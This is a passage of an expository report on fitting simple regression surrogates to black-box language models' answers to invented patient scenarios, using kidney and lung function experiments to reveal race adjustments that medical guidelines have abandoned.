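# Surrogate models as explanations of what a black-box language model has encoded

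## What a surrogate model is and what it can show about a language model

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that researchers fit to the inputs and outputs of a complex one, called the target model. *Learning from learning machines* (2021), a paper on the use of AI in science, defines a surrogate as "simply a model of a model". To build one, researchers feed the target many inputs, record its outputs, and search for a short formula or a small decision tree that gives nearly the same outputs. They can then read the formula or tree in place of the target.

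To build a surrogate for a language model, researchers question the model about thousands of invented cases, such as patients who differ in age, sex and blood pressure. They then fit a formula to its answers that shows how much each feature affects the answer. Most of the worked examples come from medicine, where researchers can compare the formula with published equations.

### Why a language model is a black box

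A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. It writes whole answers by picking a word or fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The computation uses parameters, which are numbers that developers adjust during training on a vast body of text until the predictions are good. The largest models have billions or trillions of parameters.

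This procedure doesn't assign facts to labelled places. A published equation for heart disease risk includes a number for age that anyone can look up, but a language model has no such entry. When it returns a higher risk for an older patient, the result depends on a great many parameters, which also contribute to its answers about French grammar or tax law. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, consider it practically impossible to identify what individual parameters encode, and conclude that people can observe the model's knowledge only indirectly, through its responses to prompts. This is a strong claim, since researchers with access to a model's parameters can and do study its internal computation. The work is hard, though, and Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, say that it takes a lot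 of computation, relies on fragile methods, and produces results that rarely generalise well or make sense to ordinary users.

Most users could not examine a model's parameters anyway, because the developers of many leading models keep them private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text and receive text back. A hospital that buys such a service sees only its own prompts and the answers to them. The term "black box" can describe a model whose insides are private or one whose insides are open to inspection but still unreadable. A surrogate needs only inputs and outputs, so the procedure is the same either way.

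### The definition

Write $f$ for the target model and $x$ for a scenario, meaning one simulated case written out as a prompt. Then $f(x)$ is the target's answer as a number, such as a risk in percent. The surrogate is

$$g^{*}=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

$G$ is the family of simple models the researcher considers, such as all weighted sums of the patient's features. $D$ is the distribution from which the researcher draws scenarios, which determines, for example, which ages occur and how often a patient smokes. For a candidate $g$ in $G$, $f(x)-g(x)$ is the gap between the target's answer and the candidate's answer on one scenario. Squaring the gap makes overshooting and undershooting count alike, and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}$ is the average over scenarios drawn from $D$, and "arg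 min" denotes the member of $G$ for which that average is smallest. Researchers can't average over every possible scenario, so in practice they draw $n$ of them and minimise the average over those.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so $f(x)$ has to mean either one answer or the mean of several. The surrogate receives only the input variables (age 64, smoker, and so on), while the language model receives the full text of the prompt. The wording that stays the same across scenarios is therefore part of $f$, and a researcher who rewrites the question is, strictly speaking, approximating a different function.

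*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) gives a more general version, in which the researcher minimises $L(g,h)+\lambda R(g)$. Here $h$ is the target, $L$ is any measure of disagreement with it, $R$ is a penalty for complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity the researcher will give up for simplicity. The formula above is the case where $L$ is the squared gap and there is no complexity penalty, so only the choice of $G$ keeps the surrogate simple.

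Neither version uses patients' actual outcomes. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, takes the essential difference between surrogates and the simplified models of physics or ecology to be that a surrogate's target is another model rather than a phenomenon. Fidelity, which is how closely $g$ reproduces $f$, is therefore different from accuracy, and a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model that is wrong about every patient.

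### A worked example with three variables

Suppose a language model returns the ten-year risk of heart disease for invented patients who are 50 or 70 years old, smoke or do not, and have diabetes or do not. $D$ gives the eight resulting scenarios equal weight. The model's answers are made up for illustration.

| Age | Smoker | Diabetes | Target's answer $f(x)$, % | Surrogate $g(x)$, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
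| 50 | no | no | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | yes | no | 8 | 9 |
| 50 | no | yes | 10 | 11 |
| 50 | yes | yes | 18 | 17 |
| 70 | no | no | 14 | 13 |
| 70 | yes | no | 18 | 19 |
| 70 | no | yes | 20 | 21 |
| 70 | yes | yes | 28 | 27 |

Linear regression is the method that results from taking $G$ to be all weighted sums of the input variables. "Smoker" and "diabetes" become 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the computer finds the weights with the smallest average squared gap. For these eight answers they are

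$$g(x) = -22 + 0.5\cdot\text{age} + 6\cdot\text{smoker} + 8\cdot\text{diabetes}$$

The numbers 0.5, 6 and 8 are the coefficients. A coefficient is the change in the surrogate's output when one input variable goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. Each year of age adds half a percentage point, smoking adds six points and diabetes adds eight. Because the variables have different units, a larger coefficient doesn't always mean a larger effect. The twenty years between 50 and 70 add ten points, more than diabetes does. The intercept, $-22$, is the formula's output for a newborn non-smoker without diabetes. No scenario is close to that case, so the intercept has no meaning of its own.

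R² is the share of the variation in the target's answers that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean answer, here 15. The squared distances of the eight answers from 15 add up to 408. The surrogate misses every answer by exactly one point, so its squared gaps add up to 8, and R² is $1-8/408$, or 0.98.

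The coefficient for smoking is wrong for every patient in the table, even though the fit is excellent by the usual standards. Smoking raises the answer by 4 points among patients without diabetes and by 8 among patients with diabetes. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input variable depends on the value of another. A plain weighted sum has only one coefficient for smoking, and regression sets it to the average of the two effects. If the researcher adds a term for smoking multiplied by diabetes to the family $G$, the fit becomes exact.

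The average also depends on which patients are in the sample, so a coefficient reflects both the language model and the chosen scenarios. If only one invented patient in ten had diabetes, independently of age and smoking, the smoking coefficient would drop from 6 to 4.4, even though the language model's answers had not changed.

The surrogate in the table is global because it covers the whole range of scenarios, whereas a local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one reference case. For example, if the reference case is a 50-year-old non-smoker without diabetes, changing one feature at a time gives three neighbours. The local formula $4 + 0.5\cdot(\text{age}-50) + 4\cdot\text{smoker} + 6\cdot\text{diabetes}$ matches the target exactly on all four cases. It is less accurate further away, giving 24 for the 70-year-old smoker with diabetes when the target gave 28. A doctor who wants to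 understand the answer for one patient needs the local formula, while someone who wants to know whether the model generally raises its answer for smokers needs the global one.

### Where the method comes from

Engineers began using surrogate models because detailed simulations were slow. In 1989 a simulation could take so long that researchers could run it only a few times. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) reviewed ways to choose those runs well and fit a faster predictor to the results. Engineers still use surrogates for this, often calling them metamodels or emulators. Many of the types that *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) lists, including neural networks, are no easier to interpret than the simulation.

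Psychologists came closer to the present use, because they were modelling judges whose reasoning they could not see. According to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018), Hammond pioneered the use of the "lens model", a framework for how people combine uncertain cues, to study clinical judgement, and a lot of later research on "policy capturing" grew out of that work. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) reported on judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. A weighted sum of the nine correlated 0.948 with one judge's ratings and 0.829 with another's (R² of about 0.90 and 0.69). Hoffman warned that a good fit does not reveal the mental process, and that warning still applies. The procedure is nearly the same for a language model, except that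 the model can rate many more cases, such as 20,000.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) found that formulas fitted to psychologists' judgments were slightly more accurate than the psychologists. The 29 clinical psychologists had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the questionnaire scores of 861 people. Goldberg fitted a regression formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, and then checked both the psychologists and their formulas against those diagnoses. The typical formula correlated 0.31 with the true diagnoses and the typical psychologist 0.28, and the formula did better in most of the samples. Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent from one occasion to the next, and a formula keeps the judge's general policy while dropping the random error. So a surrogate can predict the world better than its target does, and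 accurate predictions of the world don't prove that it is faithful to the target.

Machine learning took up the idea in the 1990s, when neural networks had started to outperform methods that people could read. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. An ordinary tree-building program has few training examples left towards the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can generate as many new cases as each branching needs and use the network to classify them. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the percentage of test cases on which the tree and network agreed, separately from accuracy. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% over four tasks. On a set of heart patients, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a tree that a standard program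 had learned directly from the data 71.0%. The networks were tiny, with at most 40 hidden units.

The best-known local method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain one prediction about one text, LIME makes many variants of the text by deleting words, gets the target's output for each, and fits a weighted sum that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

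Here $x$ is the original text, $z$ is a variant, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which of the original words remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the variant gets further from the original. The expression is the squared gap from the definition above, with weights for closeness to $x$ in place of the distribution $D$. LIME also caps the number of words in the formula so that a person can understand it. In one demonstration, the target classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. The local formula for one message put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

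Vidal and Ferry classify TREPAN and LIME as approximate surrogates, which researchers check against the target on a finite set of cases. Exact surrogates agree with the target in every case, and algorithms can construct them for some collections of decision trees. Researchers studying a language model through an API can check agreement only on a finite set of cases.

Researchers can also build surrogates for language models from ordinary texts instead of designed scenarios. Wei and colleagues built one, ProtoSurE, for models that classify texts such as film and hotel reviews. It compares each sentence of a review with a set of typical sentences, for example about cleanliness or service, and adds up the results. On average, it reproduced 89.6% of the target models' classifications. This kind of surrogate is suited to finding which passage decided a classification. But to find out how many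 points of risk a model adds for diabetes, researchers need cases in which they control who has diabetes.

### Other jobs under the same name

The word "surrogate" has too many meanings. *SAFE ML* (2019) lists several names for a readable imitation of a black box, including "proxy model", "shadow model" and "response surface model". It uses "surrogate model" for the opposite, a complex model that helps to train a simple one. Two other uses of the word are easy to confuse with explanation.

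One reason to imitate a model is to get predictions faster. Han and colleagues found that their fitted formulas produced estimates about 900 to 2,100 times faster than queries to the language models did, and they count this as an advantage. Developers do something similar when they "distil" a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs. An imitation built for speed can be unreadable, and it can improve on the target by correcting some of its errors, but both would be faults in an explanation.

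The other is using one black box to stand in for another. Packt's *Global surrogates*, a textbook chapter, describes an analyst who has a model's predictions but no access to the model, and who trains a second opaque model to approximate it. Researchers do something similar when they study a language model with public parameters in place of a closed commercial one. They can then examine the internal computation, but they need separate evidence that the closed model works the same way, and models from different developers often differ even in their answers. A readable formula fitted to the closed model's own answers avoids this inference from one model to another, but it does not show the internal computation.

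### The three-stage framework

Han and colleagues published their framework in April 2026 and tried it on heart disease, stroke, kidney function and lung function. It simulates scenarios, collects answers, and then fits a formula.

The researchers simulate scenarios by choosing an outcome and the input variables that might affect it, giving each variable a probability distribution, and drawing 20,000 random cases in each experiment. They turn each case into a few sentences, send these to the language model with a request for a number in a fixed format, and extract the number from the reply. Finally, they fit a regression formula to the pairs of cases and answers. In the definition, the outcome and the wording of the prompt determine $f$, the probability distributions are $D$, and the form of the regression is $G$.

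The targets were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind the leading models by the time the work appeared. The coefficients are specific to those models, but the procedure can be used on any system that answers prompts. For heart disease, the formulas had an R² between 0.683 and 0.876, close to what Hoffman got with two human judges.

The lung experiment illustrates what such a formula can show. Doctors use age, sex and height to estimate how much air a healthy person should be able to breathe out. Older equations also adjusted for race, a practice that professional guidelines now reject. Han and colleagues varied race along with the other inputs and fitted separate formulas for men and women. After adjustment for the other variables, GPT-4's estimates were 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for white women (95% confidence interval 0.156 to 0.168). For men, the difference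 was only 0.013 litres. A user who compared a handful of answers would have been unlikely to estimate either difference accurately, because the answers tended to cluster at particular values. With 20,000 cases, the formula gives a clear estimate of the average effect, which someone can compare with a published equation or another model.

The word "Black" in the prompt therefore changed GPT-4's answers by about that much, on average, across those scenarios. Han and colleagues also describe the coefficients as the degree to which a model "perceives" each variable, and as a measure of the knowledge it has encoded. The regression alone does not establish that. Their more modest description of the method, as a red-flag indicator, fits the evidence better. They accept that finding no red flag does not show that the model is free of problems, because the researchers may have picked the wrong variables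 or too simple a formula. For example, if they had left race out of the lung scenarios, no formula could have had a coefficient for it.

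## Turning a question into a hypothesis that can be tested

A question like "What does the model know about kidneys?" is too vague to fit a formula to, so a researcher has to choose an outcome that the model can return as a number, the input variables that might change it, the form of the equation that connects them, and the coefficient value that would count as an error. Han and colleagues call the result a "target hypothesis" and derive it from what doctors already know.

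The kidney experiment is the clearest example, because doctors had already settled most of these choices. They have a standard outcome and a published equation for it, and in 2021 US specialists removed the equation's term for race. The hypothesis was that language models still adjust for race.

### The outcome and the inputs

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. To measure it, doctors have to give the patient a marker substance and track how fast the body clears it. They usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The estimate is called eGFR, and a value that stays below 60 for more than three months is a sign of chronic kidney disease.

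Creatinine also varies for reasons unrelated to the kidneys, so the equations include age and sex to correct for some of that variation. Han and colleagues used age, sex and creatinine as input variables and added race, which was either White or Black.

### The CKD-EPI equation

The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, published this equation in 2009:

$$\text{eGFR}=141\times\min\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha}\times\max\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.9929^{\text{age}}\times 1.018\,[\text{if female}]\times 1.159\,[\text{if Black}]$$

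$S$ is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. The constant $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $\alpha$ is $-0.329$ for women and $-0.411$ for men. The number 141 sets the overall level, and every other term multiplies it.

When creatinine is below $\kappa$, the ratio $S/\kappa$ is less than 1, so "max" returns 1 and only the "min" term affects the estimate. Above $\kappa$, the reverse is true, so the curve bends at $\kappa$. For a man, a 10% rise in creatinine lowers the estimate by about 4% below the bend and about 11% above it.

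Each year of age multiplies the estimate by 0.9929, which lowers it by about 7% per decade. At the same age and the same creatinine, anywhere above 0.9, a woman's estimate is about 25% lower than a man's. The factor of 1.018 for women raises their estimates slightly, but $\kappa$ is also lower for women, which makes their ratio larger and lowers their estimates by more. The race term raises the estimate by 15.9% for every Black patient, whatever their age, sex or creatinine.

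Linear regression fits sums, and this equation is a product. Taking logarithms of both sides turns one into the other:

$$\log \text{eGFR}=\log\mu+\beta_1\log\min\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)+\beta_2\log\max\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)+\text{age}\cdot\log\gamma+\text{female}\cdot\log\delta+\text{Black}\cdot\log\varepsilon$$

The regression now estimates the Greek letters other than $\kappa$. It returns $\log\varepsilon$, and exponentiating that gives $\varepsilon$, the multiplier for race. For the 2009 equation, $\log\varepsilon$ is 0.148 and $\varepsilon$ is 1.159. Because the regression uses logarithms, errors count by their percentage size, so being 10% too high matters as much at an eGFR of 30 as at 120.

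CKD-EPI had obtained its coefficients in the same way, by regressing the logarithm of measured GFR on these variables. Han and colleagues used a language model's answers in place of patients' measurements, so they could compare the two sets of coefficients line by line.

### Why race was in the equation, and what counts as an error

Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. Without a correction, the equation would have underestimated their kidney function. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), the first widely used equation, MDRD (1999), already had a race term before CKD-EPI. Its developers justified the term by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, which the 2026 paper calls a misconception.

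The case for removing the race term is that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single multiplier doesn't account for how much people within a group differ. Two US kidney organisations set up a task force in July 2020. After ten months of work, it recommended that every US laboratory switch immediately to a new CKD-EPI equation without race, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

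*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) introduced the new equation. It tested two ways of removing race, using data from 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured. Deleting the 1.159 made the equation underestimate GFR in Black participants by a median of 7.1 units. Refitting the whole equation without race reduced the underestimate to 3.6 units, but the refitted equation overestimated GFR in everyone else by 3.9. The 2009 equation had overestimated GFR by 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in the others. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a page from the US government's kidney research institute, gives the refitted equation's average error as about 4% in each direction.

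So the 2021 equation is no more accurate than the old one on these figures, and it is less accurate for people who are not Black. The kidney organisations judged that this loss of accuracy was worth accepting. A researcher who treats any race multiplier other than 1 as an error adopts that judgement, which is reasonable, but the hypothesis should state it.

The reference also depends on the country. *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation* (September 2025) reports that European laboratories use the 2009 equation without its race term, partly because their databases often don't record race. The race multiplier is therefore 1, as in the American equation, but the other coefficients differ. In a European cohort, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) found that participants of African descent came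 out 3 to 5 units above the others using the 2009 equation with its race term, and 9 to 10 units below them without a race term.

### What the kidney experiment found

Han and colleagues randomly generated 20,000 invented patients, with equal numbers of each race and sex, and collected one answer per patient from each of the three models. The prompt gave the patient's age, race, sex and creatinine and asked for the eGFR to two decimal places. It did not name an equation, so a model could use the 2009 version, the 2021 version, another formula or none. The fitted formulas accounted for 84.0% to 95.7% of the variation in the answers.

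The table compares them with the published equations. The last two rows apply each formula to a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4.

| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level, $\mu$ | 141 | 142 | 156 | 137 | 178 |
| Creatinine below $\kappa$, women | −0.329 | −0.241 | −0.380 | −0.856 | −0.274 |
| Creatinine below $\kappa$, men | −0.411 | −0.302 | −0.390 | −0.677 | −0.495 |
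| Creatinine above $\kappa$ | −1.209 | −1.200 | −1.054 | −1.085 | −1.355 |
| Each year of age | 0.9929 | 0.9938 | 0.9919 | 0.9934 | 0.9894 |
| Female | 1.018 | 1.012 | 1.187 | 1.054 | 1.056 |
| Black | 1.159 | none | 1.153 | 1.227 | 1.008 |
| eGFR if the man is white | 54 | 58 | 60 | 57 | 52 |
| eGFR if the man is Black | 62 | 58 | 69 | 70 | 52 |

GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same age, sex and creatinine. That is almost exactly the adjustment that US specialists had abandoned, and the confidence interval for the ratio (1.149 to 1.158) falls inside the confidence interval for the 2009 coefficient. The adjustment adds nine units to the estimate for the man in the table.

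Claude 3.5 Sonnet's multiplier was larger still, at 22.7%. Its formula gives the white man an eGFR of 57, in the range where a doctor would suspect chronic kidney disease, and the Black man 70, well above that range, although their blood tests are identical. Han and colleagues warn that such overestimates can hide kidney damage in Black patients and delay treatment. When Inker and colleagues deleted the 1.159 multiplier from the 2009 equation, the estimated number of Black adults in the US with an eGFR below 60 rose from 2.1 million to 3.3 million.

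Gemini 1.5 Pro's multiplier was 1.008, which changes the result for the man in the table by less than half a unit, too little for any doctor to act on. The model's answers hardly depended on race in these scenarios, but this doesn't show that it has encoded no such association.

Even so, Gemini's confidence interval (1.005 to 1.010) excludes 1, so the effect is statistically significant. With 20,000 cases, almost any effect will be. A hypothesis that says only "the multiplier differs from 1" would have been confirmed for all three models, so it is better to fix in advance how large a difference would matter. The same problem arises when the reference gives only the direction of an effect. In the heart disease experiment, Gemini's risk estimates fell slightly as uric acid rose, whereas the medical literature reports that risk rises, and Han and colleagues report this as a contradiction. The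 sign is wrong, but a rise in uric acid from 4 to 8 milligrams per decilitre lowered the estimated risk by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Han and colleagues also describe some models as more biased than "the refuted race-based equations". This is true of Claude compared with the 2009 equation, but the older MDRD equation had a race multiplier of 1.212, only slightly below Claude's 1.227. Code that applies the older multiplier still appears in new work, including an example in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026). Claude may have been using the older formula or a mixture, and the coefficient alone doesn't show which. A researcher could test the idea by fitting an equation of the MDRD form to the same answers, which Han and colleagues have published along with their code, and checking whether it fits better.

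None of the models simply reproduced a CKD-EPI equation. GPT-4's answers averaged 111.7 and Claude's 108.9 over the simulated patients, while the two published equations averaged 92.7 and 97.4. The coefficients for sex also differed. For creatinine above 0.9, the published equations give a woman an estimate about 25% lower than a man's, but GPT-4's formula gives one only 9% lower. Relative to men, its estimates for women were therefore about a fifth too high, a larger discrepancy than the one for race. Han and colleagues don't discuss it. Their hypothesis was about race, so they had decided in advance how to interpret only the race coefficient, and they say that judging each coefficient medically was beyond their scope.

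### Asking the model directly

A much easier way to look for the race adjustment is to ask the model how it would do the calculation. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race.

Some answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question "How do I calculate eGFR?" recommended using race, even though the question had not mentioned it. Some defended this with false statements about Black people's muscle mass. For lung capacity, race-based answers appeared only when the question specified a Black man or woman. The answers also changed from one run to the next, and Bard responded when asked how to "estimate" eGFR but not when asked how to "calculate" it.

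Direct questions can turn up things that nobody planned to look for. Omiye and colleagues found invented equations, for example, and false claims about muscle that a regression on numerical answers would not have revealed. But their results are counts of bad answers out of five, which can't show how far a patient's estimate would move. Nine questions are also too few to estimate a rate of bias with any precision. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, from 2024, put the same nine to two medical models from Google, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Several of Med-PaLM 2's answers, including the one on lung capacity, had no inappropriate racial content, but others repeated faults that Omiye and colleagues had described.

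A model's statements about a method can also differ from its output for individual patients. In one answer to Omiye and colleagues, GPT-4 put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people than for white people of the same age and size. If it had applied that figure to individual patients, the race coefficients in the lung experiment would have been large and about equal for men and women.

### The lung function experiment

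They were not. The GPT-4 differences mentioned earlier were in forced vital capacity (FVC), all the air a patient can blow out in one breath. Han and colleagues also asked for FEV1, the amount blown out in the first second, and peak flow, the fastest rate reached. The table shows the race coefficients for all three models. Each model again gave one answer per patient.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
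|---|---|---|---|
| FVC, men (litres) | −0.013 | −0.438 | −0.236 |
| FVC, women (litres) | −0.162 | −0.357 | −0.161 |
| FEV1, men (litres) | −0.263 | −0.439 | −0.359 |
| FEV1, women (litres) | −0.074 | −0.285 | −0.162 |
| Peak flow, men (litres per minute) | −27.8 | −38.5 | −6.7 |
| Peak flow, women (litres per minute) | −18.3 | −20.2 | −21.3 |

All eighteen are negative, but they follow no consistent rule. GPT-4 lowered FVC more for Black women than for Black men, and did the opposite for FEV1. Its average FVC estimate was 3.85 litres, so the reduction was about 4% of the average for Black women and well under 1% for Black men, both far below the 10–15% it had stated. For Black men, it also lowered FEV1 by a quarter of a litre but barely changed FVC, which is odd because FEV1 is part of FVC.

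Gemini made almost no race adjustment for kidneys, yet it lowered its estimates of lung function (FVC and FEV1) by 0.16 to 0.36 litres for Black patients. Finding little adjustment for one organ therefore doesn't rule it out for another.

The reference value here is zero, because lung specialists have also moved away from race-specific equations. As with kidneys, choosing the replacement involves a judgement. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) calculates that using the new race-averaged equations amounts to assuming that social conditions caused 62% of the difference in lung function between Black and white Americans in survey data from 2007 to 2012.

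### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all three of these models, and researchers have tested some newer ones for racial bias, though with different tasks. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, from June 2026, compared how accurately models diagnosed patients of different races. GPT-5 showed no significant differences when working from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed three and Gemini 2.5 Flash one, all among men. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in the 108 comparisons at the usual threshold, so these four are weak evidence of bias in any of the models.

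*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, from May 2026, examined the patients that models describe when they make up cases of a disease. Earlier work had found that GPT-4 seriously misrepresented the racial mix of patients for 12 of 18 conditions (67%). The figure was 78% for o3-mini and 89% for DeepSeek-R1, which both write out their reasoning before answering. Both overrepresented Black patients in cases of conditions stereotypically linked to Black people, such as sarcoidosis and high blood pressure.

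In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (March 2025), clinicians and engineers also tried to provoke bad answers. Counting faults of every kind, not only bias, they judged 16% of GPT-4's answers inappropriate and 20.4% of its successor GPT-4o's, so a newer model does not necessarily give fewer inappropriate answers.

These studies cannot show what race multiplier a current model applies to eGFR. To find out, someone would have to rerun the kidney experiment, which would take 20,000 short prompts per model.

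### What the design cannot find

A surrogate has coefficients only for the inputs that the researchers varied. Han and colleagues left race out of their heart disease and stroke experiments, although the Pooled Cohort Equations, the standard American tool for heart disease risk and one of their benchmarks, include it. The heart disease scenarios used 20 other risk factors, so the 200,000 answers from each model contain no information on whether the models treat Black and white heart patients differently. The kidney experiment likewise contains no information about Asian or Hispanic patients.

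A surrogate can also miss a relation when it has all the inputs but its equation has no term for that relation. The kidney formula has a single race multiplier for both sexes. Suppose a model raised its estimates by 21% for Black women and by 10% for Black men. With equal numbers of each, the regression would return a multiplier of about 1.15, close to GPT-4's actual figure, which would not reveal the difference. The lung experiment could detect a difference between the sexes because the researchers fitted the sexes separately. Neither design would reveal that a race adjustment applied only to older patients, or only to those with high creatinine.

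Adding a term for every possible effect isn't practical. Twenty inputs make 190 pairs, before counting combinations of three or effects that rise and then fall. For most of those terms, there is no published medical value to compare the result with, so the researcher would have a long list of numbers and no way to tell which were errors.

The choice of outcome also limits the search. The outcomes in the kidney and lung experiments were measurements, but a model could return the same number for two patients and still advise them differently. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's recommendations on referrals and imaging varied by race when the clinical details were identical.

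Gemini's results show why Han and colleagues were right to caution that finding no bias "does not guarantee immunity". If they had stopped at the kidney experiment, Gemini would have looked like the model without racial bias.

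## Choosing the simulated scenarios

After choosing the input variables, a researcher has to decide which combinations of their values to include in the prompts. In the kidney experiment, a computer generated 20,000 patients at random. The researchers could instead have asked about every combination of a few chosen values, or taken one typical patient and changed a single detail at a time. The choice affects how much the experiment costs and which effects the researcher can estimate. It can also change the surrogate's coefficients, even if the language model's answer to each prompt would stay the same.

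### Why researchers invent the cases

Han and colleagues give two reasons for inventing patients instead of using the many thousands of real records that hospitals and research databases already hold. If the language model's training text included those records, the model could repeat what it had memorised, and its answers would reveal little about how much age or blood pressure affects those answers. Sending real records to a company's API also puts patients' privacy at risk.

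The inputs in real records are also correlated. Han and colleagues tested their finished heart disease formulas on the records of 357,113 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Chronic kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were each about four times as common among people a standard calculator rated high-risk as among those it rated low-risk, although the calculator uses neither condition. If older patients nearly always have more illnesses, a regression has trouble separating the effect of age on the model's answers from the effect of the illnesses. When two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of each estimated coefficient grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so at a correlation of 0.9 the researcher needs more than five times as many cases for the same precision. With invented patients, the researcher can set the correlation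 to zero.

Real records also include few people with rare conditions. Only 1.0% of the UK Biobank participants had chronic kidney disease, so 20,000 of their records would contain about 200 people with the disease, compared with about 10,000 in the simulated scenarios. Other things being equal, using the real records would make the confidence interval for the kidney disease coefficient about five times as wide.

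### Three sampling designs

Han and colleagues generated their scenarios at random. For each continuous variable, such as blood pressure, they used a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a long tail of high values. They set its median and either its 1st or its 99th percentile so that the distribution covered both healthy and diseased states, then cut off 0.1% at each end. They split yes/no variables evenly. They drew every variable independently except total cholesterol, which they calculated from three other blood fats and left out of the regression.

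When the researcher draws inputs at random, each scenario helps to estimate every coefficient, and adding another input doesn't multiply the number of scenarios. Continuous inputs take values all along their range, so the researcher can look for curves and thresholds afterwards. The researcher can also detect interactions, as long as the combination occurs often enough. Two yes/no conditions occur together in about 5,000 of 20,000 scenarios, but any particular combination of ten occurs in only about 20.

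A full factorial design contains every combination of the values chosen for each input. Each value of one input occurs equally often with each value of every other input, so the inputs are uncorrelated and the researcher can estimate interactions of any order. But the number of scenarios grows very quickly as inputs are added. Researchers can run a balanced fraction of the combinations instead. Eight scenarios are enough to estimate the separate effects of seven yes/no inputs, but only if those inputs don't interact. A factorial design also provides no information about values between the chosen ones. If the scenarios include only patients aged 50 and 70, the researcher can't tell whether the risk estimate rises steadily or jumps at 65.

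Changing one input at a time requires the fewest queries. The researcher starts from a reference case, changes one input, records the answer, and restores the input before changing the next. This produces a local surrogate. Because no scenario changes two inputs, the answers give no information about interactions, even if the researcher repeats the queries.

| | Random draws | Full factorial | One factor at a time |
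|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios for 20 yes/no inputs | the researcher's choice, such as 20,000 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| Scenarios for 20 inputs with three values each | the researcher's choice | about 3.5 billion | 41 |
| What it can estimate | average effects over a wide range, and interactions between common features | average effects and all interactions | effects close to the reference case |
| What it misses | rare combinations | values between the chosen ones | interactions, and cases far from the reference |

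### Why coefficients depend on the mix of scenarios

In the example at the start of the report, the smoking coefficient fell from 6 to 4.4 when diabetes became rarer among the invented patients. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a language model's risk estimates, in percent, follow the formula

$$f = 2 + 4a + 4b + 12ab$$

where $a$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and $b$ is 1 if the patient has chronic kidney disease. The estimate is 2% for a patient with neither condition, 6% with either one, and 22% with both. Diabetes therefore adds 4 points for patients without kidney disease and 16 points for patients with it.

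Now suppose that the researcher fits a plain weighted sum with no term for $ab$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, the fitted coefficient of $a$ is the average answer for patients with diabetes minus the average answer for patients without it:

$$\begin{aligned}
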